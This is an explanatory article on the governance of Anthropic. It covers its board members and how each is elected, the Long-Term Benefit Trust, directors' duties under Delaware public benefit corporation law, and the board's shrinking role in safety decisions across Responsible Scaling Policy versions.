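# Anthropic's Board of Directors: members, appointments and power

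## The first board and the directors' legal duties, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic is the American company that develops the AI model Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and its shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its board of directors has seven seats. The board picks the chief executive, supervises the senior managers and makes the biggest decisions, while the managers run the company from day to day.

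In most companies, every share carries one vote and the shareholders elect all the directors. A company can also issue several classes of stock and let each class elect particular directors. Its charter, the founding document it files with the state, sets out which class elects whom. Anthropic's charter lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect and remove four of the seven directors. The Trust holds this power through its Class T stock, which has no economic value. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that four trustees were serving in October 2026 and one place was open.

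| Director | Position | Who elected them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president of Anthropic; chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | General partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm | Investors holding voting preferred stock |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
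| Chris Liddell | Former chief financial officer of Microsoft | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant on October 7, 2026 | Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent, held the seat until May 2026 | The Trust fills it |

The right-hand column follows *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer who worked through the charter as it stood before the listing. Liddell's entry is inferred by elimination, because Anthropic did not mention the Trust when it announced his appointment. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the seven. Excluding the Amodeis and Razavi leaves only the four directors needed for a majority, including Liddell, which supports the inference.

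Nobody appears to have taken Kreps's seat. It was empty on October 7, and Anthropic's *Announcements* from late October to November 10 include no new director. This vacancy matters more than most because it leaves the Trust-elected directors as three of six, and under the pre-listing charter, as loops read it, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote.

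### The duty to balance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, or PBC, a type of for-profit company that Delaware law has recognized since 2013. Section 362 of the state's corporation statute requires a PBC to name a specific public benefit in its charter and requires its managers to balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term ...", as quoted by Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three are lawyers who advised the company on the Trust's design.

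In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, the company told investors that it is "required" to. The later wording is closer to section 365 of the statute, under which directors "shall" balance the interests. The earlier wording is still a fair guide to how the duty works in practice, because section 365 also makes it very hard to breach. A director satisfies the duty with any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

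Suppose the directors hold back a finished model for six months because tests suggest it could help people build weapons, and the delay costs billions of dollars in sales. A shareholder who sued, arguing that the board gave too little weight to shareholders' money, would very probably lose. The directors could rebut any claim that they acted in ignorance by producing test results, a revenue estimate and minutes of a real discussion. The plaintiff might do better by finding a conflict of interest, such as a director's large holding in a competitor that gained from the delay. Owning Anthropic stock is not by itself a conflict. Otherwise, the plaintiff would have to persuade a judge that no sensible person would have waited, which is close to hopeless when the model might help people build weapons.

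Winning a lawsuit might not bring in much money either. Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do so. Charters cannot do this for disloyalty or bad faith, but under Section 365, unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance the required interests does not in itself count as either. A court order to reconsider the decision would be a more realistic outcome.

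Directors of an ordinary corporation who delayed a model out of caution would often face no more legal risk than directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Courts defer to business judgment, and a careful board can nearly always describe caution as good for long-run profits. The legal difference matters when directors admit that a decision benefits the public at shareholders' expense. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, ruling for eBay against the controlling directors of the classified-ads site Craigslist, held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a corporate policy by citing a purpose that openly gave up on shareholder value. A PBC's directors can write in the minutes that they delayed a model for the public's sake and expect the delay to cost money.

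The contrast is sharper when a company is being sold. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, Gadinis argued, refusing such a high price would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a PBC could consider the buyer's likely conduct as well as the price.

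Directors who read the same alarming tests, discussed them properly and released the model anyway would also be nearly as safe from a shareholder who thought they had neglected humanity. The statute allows Anthropic's board to be cautious but gives it very little legal reason to be.

### Who can go to court

Under Section 367, shareholders of a private company can sue over the balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

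The $2 million alternative makes the threshold far easier to meet at Anthropic. Kahn reported that investors valued the company at $965 billion in a May 2026 funding round, when 2% of the stock was worth about $19 billion. The Associated Press put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, which makes 2% worth $35 billion, or 17,500 times the $2 million alternative. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A small pension fund or a rich individual can now meet the threshold, whereas before the listing only founders, a few giant investors or a large coalition could have.

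A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf must also generally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, and must either ask the board to act first or explain why asking would be useless. Courts have little experience with the duty. Few PBCs are publicly listed, and ABC News named only far smaller ones, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems.

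A member of the public who owns no shares cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Section 365 specifies that directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A city that suffered an attack carried out with Claude's help could sue Anthropic for its losses under ordinary liability law, and might win, but it could not ask a court to rule that the directors had given its safety too little weight. The Trust's purpose matches the company's, but it holds only one share of Class T stock, which is far less than 2% of the shares and has no market value. On the wording of section 367, the Trust could not sue to enforce the balancing duty on the basis of that share, but it can enforce the duty by replacing directors.

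Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its status as a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It gave this lack of accountability as its reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts that bear on those standards, and an assessment of how the company did. Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have it audited by an outsider, unless the company's charter or bylaws do. The board has a lot of freedom because it both chooses the standards and assesses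 the company against them. Experts whom the Associated Press interviewed for the ABC News story made much the same complaint about how Anthropic can measure its benefit to society.

A judge is unlikely to pressure a board that wants to delay a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. That depends on who the directors are and who can replace them.

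### The founders and the first outside directors

Dario Amodei and his sister, Daniela Amodei, have both sat on Anthropic's board since its early days. He had led research at OpenAI and she had run safety and policy there before they became Anthropic's chief executive and president. Founders of young companies commonly hold board seats because they own much of the common stock whose holders elect them, and because investors are backing them personally. As directors, they help to supervise themselves. Anthropic also lists Daniela Amodei as chairperson of the board, which oversees her brother.

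According to Morley and colleagues, the board had five seats when the company announced the Trust in 2023. The Trust was to elect one director at first, but did not do so until 2024. In the meantime, the directors were Luke Muehlhauser, Yasmin Razavi and the two Amodei siblings. With all four voting, a majority required at least one of the siblings.

Muehlhauser oversaw grants on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It is unclear when he joined the board or which shareholders elected him. The Trust did not elect him, since its first director arrived only as he was leaving, and the seat that Anthropic created for new investors in 2023 went to Razavi. That leaves the common shareholders or the investors from earlier rounds, who included Moskovitz. Muehlhauser was outside the company's management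 but had connections to it through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz had invested in the 2021 round, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei.

He left in May 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*. He had been the only outside director who worked on the risks of AI for a living. None of the outside directors in the table above has that background. They have run or financed large businesses, and Liddell has also served in the White House.

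Spark Capital led Anthropic's $450 million Series C round in May 2023. When the round closed, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Trust's Class T stock and a board seat whose director the Series C and later investors would elect. The new seat was meant to have investors' views "directly represented" on the board. Under this description, the investors hold the seat as a class, and Spark has no permanent right to it. Razavi, a partner at Spark, has filled the seat since it was created.

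For a time, this preferred-stock director had unusual power. Earlier versions of the charter, loops found, referred to a list of matters in an unpublished agreement. The company could act on those matters only with the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred-stock director alone. Three votes on a five-member board make 60%, so a bare majority would have fallen just short. By September 2026 the charter no longer contained that rule, but it still gave the director a narrower power. If the company issued certain kinds of new stock without this director's approval, such as stock for an employee option plan, provisions protecting investors from dilution would take effect. A private agreement with investors may have given the director more power.

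### Large investors without seats

Three other backers invested much more than Spark, but none got a board seat. The earliest was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He and his companies put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, most of that year's $580 million round. Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview that he had seen enough warning signs about Bankman-Fried to give him non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

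The precaution proved useful within months. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators inherited a stake in Anthropic that Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at roughly 8%. They held it for more than a year but had no say in running the company. In March 2024 they sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million, and within a few months they sold the rest for about $450 million.

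Amazon and Google invested on similar terms. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, through notes that convert into non-voting preferred stock. It raised the recorded value of its holding by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report as cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, according to legal filings that the New York Times reported that March. The terms capped Google's stake at 15% and gave it no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer. Amazon has also accepted a cap, of 12%, according to listing documents reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Neither company held voting preferred stock, so neither could help choose the preferred-stock director. After the listing, Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N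 stock, which generally has no vote.

Anthropic had good reasons not to give Amazon or Google a board seat or voting rights. Both companies sell it computing power and build competing models, so a director from either would have heard a rival's plans. US antitrust law also restricts one person, or one company through its representatives, from sitting on the boards of two competitors. Voting rights would also have made it easier for regulators to treat the investments as partial takeovers.

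Regulators still examined Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry into Amazon in September 2024 because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small for a merger review, so it did not decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, meaning the ability to shape its commercial policy, which is a lower bar than control. That same month, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies as part of the case over Google's search monopoly. It withdrew the request in March 2025.

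In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the cloud companies had obtained various rights to be consulted and some rights of control and exclusivity, while the AI developers had promised to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but their findings suggest that a large investor can have more influence than its board seats indicate.

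Under contracts published with the listing, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, Rijo reported, and Amazon's money also comes in stages. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock at the listing. Zinner noted that this reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. A board that delayed a profitable model might therefore put some of the company's funding at risk, even if no investor cast a vote. Outsiders cannot judge how much, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets.

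## How the Trust came to elect most directors, 2023 to 2026

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents, which provided for it to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had outside lawyers look for flaws in the design and fix them. By the close of the Series C round in May 2023, the committee had become a trust under Delaware law. Anthropic then amended its charter and gave the Trust the new Class T stock.

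The trustees decide among themselves whom to elect to the board, without a vote of the other shareholders, and can remove a director the same way. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one, according to loops. The number of shares makes no difference, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain large transactions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Under that version, the trustees get five calendar days' notice before stock carrying half or more of the votes changes hands. This notice doesn't let the trustees veto a deal, so if they dislike one, they have to rely on their directors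 to oppose it or replace them with directors who will.

The number of directors the Trust could elect rose in steps that depended on the date and on how much money Anthropic had raised. The last step, to a majority, was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came earlier. Anthropic met the fundraising condition first. According to an update in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the Trust gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, which implies that the board made its determination around March of that year. Anthropic had wanted a gradual start so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and needs more checks as its effects on society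 grow.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend
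- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity that hosted effective altruism projects

Since then the trustees have elected their own colleagues and successors. Terms last one year, and a trustee can serve several, as Shah has. Because terms are short, a trustee who loses the others' support could lose the seat within months. In January 2026 Anthropic said the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", a phrase that leaves unclear how much influence the company has.

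### The reasons for a different kind of stockholder

Anthropic's case for the Trust in 2023 rested on externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. A business that finds Claude unreliable can demand a lower price or leave, but someone who falls ill because a stranger used an AI model to make a pathogen has no such leverage. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves people outside the deal worse as the effects on them grow. It thought AI's effects might be larger than those of any earlier technology, and that the law had not caught up with AI as it had with other risky industries.

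The company wanted the trustees for rare and extreme situations, and did not expect them to interfere in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, management might be tempted to put being first to market above everything else. Directors elected by the Trust would have a reason to insist on careful tests for catastrophic risks, or on security strong enough to keep out a foreign government.

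Class T stock changes only who elects and removes directors. It does not change who can sue them, and the company can still pay them in stock, as companies often do.

Dario Amodei has claimed only limited authority for the Trust and has supported outside oversight of AI companies. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that giving the trustees control of Anthropic's board did not mean that they, or Anthropic, should make humanity's decisions about extremely powerful AI. If Anthropic ever did play so large a part, he said, he would want a much wider group of people from around the world to be involved. When *60 Minutes* asked him in November 2025 who had elected him, he answered that no one had, and gave this as a reason for regulating AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted AI companies among the actors that might use the technology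 to seize power, and wrote that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

### Four appointments in two years

On May 29, 2024, Anthropic announced the first director chosen by the Trust, Jay Kreps. He was co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, whose software moves data between a business's systems in real time. Anthropic gave commercial reasons for the appointment, saying that Kreps had built and scaled technology companies and that his knowledge of data systems would help it make products for its business customers. Muehlhauser left at the same time, so the board still had four members.

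Anthropic announced the trustees' next appointment a year later, on May 28, 2025. They had chosen Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix for over 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. In the announcement, Shah gave reasons closer to the Trust's purpose, citing Hastings's philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society as well as his experience as a leader. Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College, where he had studied, for a research program on AI and humanity.

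Chris Liddell joined the board on February 13, 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. In Anthropic's announcement, Daniela Amodei praised his record of helping organizations in technology, public service and governance "when the stakes are highest". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted his key role in taking General Motors public. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its own listing eight months after he joined.

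On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced the fourth new director, Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of Novartis. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, and early in his career he worked on HIV, malaria and tuberculosis programs in India, Africa and South America. Shah said Narasimhan had spent his career handling breakthrough science responsibly. Daniela Amodei pointed to his experience of getting new technology to people safely in a heavily regulated industry. Anthropic wrote that his appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board.

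| Date | Change | Trust-elected directors | All directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates Class T stock | 0 | 4 |
| May 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 1 | 4 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 2 | 5 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 | 6 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 | 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 6 |

The table counts Liddell as the Trust's choice, as loops does. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, at first did too, but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei toward the majority. The old plan for a five-seat board gives some support for this. According to a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, the Trust was eventually to replace both Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei, so her seat could have passed to the Trust while she stayed in it.

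Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the Class T directors make up a majority of the authorized seats, but does not name them there. Liddell is still more likely than Daniela Amodei, the company's president, to hold the fourth Class T seat. Anthropic presents the trustees as independent of management, so it would be strange for them to give her one of their seats. If Kingston is right that she holds it, though, the Trust had put only three outsiders on the board by April 2026, and the trustees could remove her from it.

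### Three against three

The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps announced on LinkedIn on May 22, 2026, that he had stepped down. Kingston and loops both mention his announcement, but neither reports a reason from Kreps himself. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. The conflict may have involved IBM, which develops and sells AI models and completed its purchase of Kreps's company on March 17 (Confluent, 2026). That is a guess based on the timing, and he may have had quite different reasons.

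Kreps's departure changed the result of any vote that set all the Trust-elected directors against all the others. Suppose Dario Amodei proposes to release a model, Daniela Amodei and Razavi support him, and the three Trust-elected directors want to wait. The vote is 3–3, and a tied motion normally fails. Under the charter in force before the listing, however, the chief executive gets a second vote to break the tie, so the board approves the release 4–3. If Kreps had stayed and voted with the other Trust-elected directors, the motion would have failed 4–3.

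Suppose instead that the Trust-elected directors move to delay the release. Another 3–3 split would defeat the motion, and Amodei would not need his second vote. With six directors, his side could pass its own motions and block the other side's.

A motion to dismiss Amodei as chief executive would be harder to predict. He would lose the tie-breaking vote because of his obvious conflict of interest, but the charter as it stood in March 2025 left him his ordinary vote. If he cast it and the two sides held together, the motion would fail 3–3. It might also fail if he attended but abstained, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present, and three of six is not a majority. If he left the meeting, three votes out of five would be enough. Otherwise the Trust-elected directors would need a vote from his sister or from Razavi.

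Real directors do not have to vote in blocs, and they owe the same legal duties no matter who elected them. The trustees could also have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, as loops urged them to do in October.

In April 2026, directors elected by the Trust held four of the seven board seats, or 57%, but that majority may have been too small for some decisions. If the old 61% rule still applied, they would have needed a fifth vote on the matters it covered. A private agreement listed those matters, which might have included dismissing the chief executive.

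### Late seats and private agreements

Critics were complaining about empty board seats two years before Kreps left the board. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman pointed out that Vox had reported in 2023 that the Trust would elect a fifth director that fall. Anthropic had not said whether it had. Within days, Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment. Another critic noted that Kreps had in effect replaced Muehlhauser, so the board still lacked the promised fifth director.

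The longer delay came after about November 2024, when the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. It did not have a majority until April 2026, some 17 months later. That still met Anthropic's promise of a majority within four years of the Series C round, with a year to spare. The milestones set the earliest dates on which the trustees could act, and spending months looking for the right director is reasonable. Still, directors elected by the founders and investors outnumbered the Trust's directors until February 2026, long after the charter had stopped requiring it.

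The trustees were also slow to replace their own members. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In a statement quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The first new trustee, Richard Fontaine, joined in June 2025. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

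Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that Anthropic kept the trust agreement, which governs the trustees' powers, private. It was still private when loops wrote in October 2026. Anthropic had said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large. Stein-Perlman could think of no good reason to hide the details unless they would make the company look bad. That goes a little far, since companies routinely keep agreements with their investors private. But Anthropic was citing the Trust as a reason for the public to have confidence in the company, and the public could not check how strong the Trust was.

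The charter resolved only some of these questions. Stein-Perlman read it in June 2024, found no obvious trap and took that as mildly good news, but concluded that the crucial answers were in the trust agreement. Later, loops noticed that the charter implies the Trust is also party to a voting agreement, another private contract, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways.

One provision of the trust agreement worried Stein-Perlman because its purpose was unclear. Morley and colleagues had disclosed that the company, and groups of stockholders with large and long-held stakes, could "enforce" the Trust. The ordinary explanation is that the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected its purpose, so someone else needs that right. Stein-Perlman later heard from an independent person that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees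 break the rules. It is still awkward that the company and investors hold this right, because the Trust is meant to weigh their interests against the public's.

Anthropic has addressed some of the criticism by listing its directors and trustees on its website, which made changes easier to notice. It had also called the Trust an experiment from the beginning and said it was not ready to recommend the design to other companies.

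### How independent the trustees are

A trustee may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, but that rule did not prevent Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from leaving the Trust to work for the company in 2026. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January, when Anthropic also announced that Bahl and Robinson were leaving. Shah said the Trust needed people who understood AI's part in the competition between countries. Kahn reported that Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

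By the end of the summer he was working for Anthropic's management. He may have followed every rule while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to please its managers, even if he owns no shares. His vote mattered a lot because the Trust had only three members (Cuéllar, Shah and Fontaine) for most of his time there. In those months it appointed Narasimhan and probably Liddell to the board that supervises Anthropic's management.

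None of this shows that the prospect of a job influenced either appointment, but other professions have tried to guard against that risk. In the United States, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a public company if someone from its audit team has become that company's finance chief within the past year. If Anthropic's trust agreement contains any waiting period, it did not stop Cuéllar from moving directly from the Trust to his new job.

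The two newest trustees raise fewer doubts. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and made his reputation long before Anthropic existed. Kingston noted that Bernanke had also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The endorsement suggests that he was not chosen to reassure investors.

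Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Anthropic announced on October 21, has a closer connection to the company. He helped find evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. As senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he also helped its members get access to Claude and other models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The faculty's dean announced that Stubbs was giving up the post on October 1. He still sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI, so he could advise one of Anthropic's customers while helping to oversee Anthropic. This is a much smaller problem than Cuéllar's move, because buying a product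 for a university does not give the buyer a stake in the seller's profits. Harvard could also handle it by keeping him out of decisions about which models to buy.

A trustee can be independent and still know too little about AI to notice when a director is failing. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well, but not the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Stubbs helps because he has scientific judgment and uses AI in his research every day. But none of the four trustees in office that October had made a career of studying how to keep AI systems under control, as Christiano had.

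## The board's part in safety decisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which safeguards and risk reports its models require as they become more capable. The company adopted it voluntarily in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Each version divides decisions among the chief executive, the board, the Trust and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

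### From approving tests to approving rules

Version 1.0 required the directors to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust, and to approve the tests that staff would use to find out whether a model had become dangerous. Staff sent the results to the board and the Trust, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reported to both every quarter. In May 2024 Anthropic went further and described its directors as responsible for "signing off on high-stakes decisions, like deployments of new frontier models". It also called them independent of the people who made the plans, which overstated their independence because two of the four directors ran the company.

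The board was already losing control over the tests. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the notes to its version history that staff had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of how well a model can act on its own, although one reading of the policy required a formal update first, which would have needed the board's approval. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, ended the board's advance approval. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical.

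From version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy onward, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the two to share a decision to proceed, and the evidence for it, with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". The directors' consent was not necessary, but they could object before the training or release went ahead.

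Version 2.1, in March 2025, changed the capability thresholds but not these roles. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the security standard for Anthropic's next class of models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The policy required the board to approve even a small edit like this one. At the time, the Trust had elected only one of the four directors.

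### The rewrite of February 2026

The board's most important safety decision on record is probably its approval of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new version drops that general commitment. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

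The directors therefore gave up the clearest rule they could have cited to insist on a pause. By then the Trust had probably elected three of the six directors. The policy also required the company to consult the Trust. Neither the directors' individual votes nor the trustees' advice is public.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether it is adequate and about any resulting training or release plans. They "promptly share" the decision with the board and the Trust after making it, whereas under version 2.2 the directors heard before the company went ahead. Under the policy, a model released between reports need not go to the board.

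The one large exception is that the Risk Report needs the "explicit approval" of both the board and the Trust if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to release a model. For example, tests might suggest that a new model could help a small team make a biological weapon, but Anthropic might want to release it anyway because rivals' models already give nearly as much help.

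This is the strongest safety power the policy gives either body, but it has two weak points. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so a member of management may decide whether an argument played a major role. While Kreps's seat was empty, Dario Amodei's tie-breaking vote could also have secured the board's approval under the pre-listing charter, leaving the Trust's separate approval as the only real obstacle.

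The next four versions changed less. In April, version 3.1 made it clearer that Anthropic could pause whenever it saw fit, and version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, revised the threshold for automated research and limited the fully unredacted reports to a smaller group of employees, numbering at least 200. It divides the main decisions as follows:

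| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans based on it | Decide | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| The same, when marginal risk plays a major role | Approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Changing the RSP | Propose | Approves | Gives advice |
| Requiring an outside review of a Risk Report | Can arrange one | No stated right | Can require one |
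| Choosing the outside reviewers | Choose | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Ruling that a public report omits too much | Either can | Can | Can |
| Handling staff reports of rule-breaking | The officer is one recipient | Gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious cases | No stated role |

Under the RSP, the Trust can stop company decisions only when marginal risk plays a major role. This power is narrower than the one described in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German. In other cases, the trustees have to work through outside reviewers, their regular briefings from management, or the directors they elect. They also have some chance to address the public directly, as they did in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The board only has to consult the trustees before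 changing the RSP, so it could remove their power of approval, although they could respond by replacing directors.

### Who can stop a release

According to Sharma's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release, delay, restrict or withhold it. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for such decisions to go to the board.

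Anthropic's directors do not strictly need an explicit rule to stop a release. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the charter provides otherwise, so a majority of the directors could order Dario Amodei to hold a model back, whatever the RSP lets him decide. They could also dismiss him. But without a rule that makes a release wait for their approval, they would have to hear about the danger in time, call a meeting and agree to step in. That is hard for part-time directors who depend on management for most of their information.

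The Anthropic board's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. In Sharma's account of the prospectus, the committee "helps oversee" model safety and security, which suggests supervision more than a veto. Under Delaware law, a committee has only the powers that the board or the bylaws give it, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a charter for this one. OpenAI's equivalent committee, by contrast, has explicit authority to halt a release.

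Neither member has worked professionally on AI safety. Narasimhan's experience is more relevant than Liddell's, because running a drug company involves judging whether evidence of safety is good enough when delays are expensive. But Novartis must convince regulators who can refuse to approve a drug, whereas at Anthropic he would sometimes have to refuse approval himself, relying on tests that the company's own staff designed. Liddell knows how large companies manage financial risk and how the White House works, which helps with other parts of the job. With only two members, the committee has nobody to break a tie, and neither member can make up for the other's lack of technical background. The committee could hire its own experts if the board has given it the money and authority.

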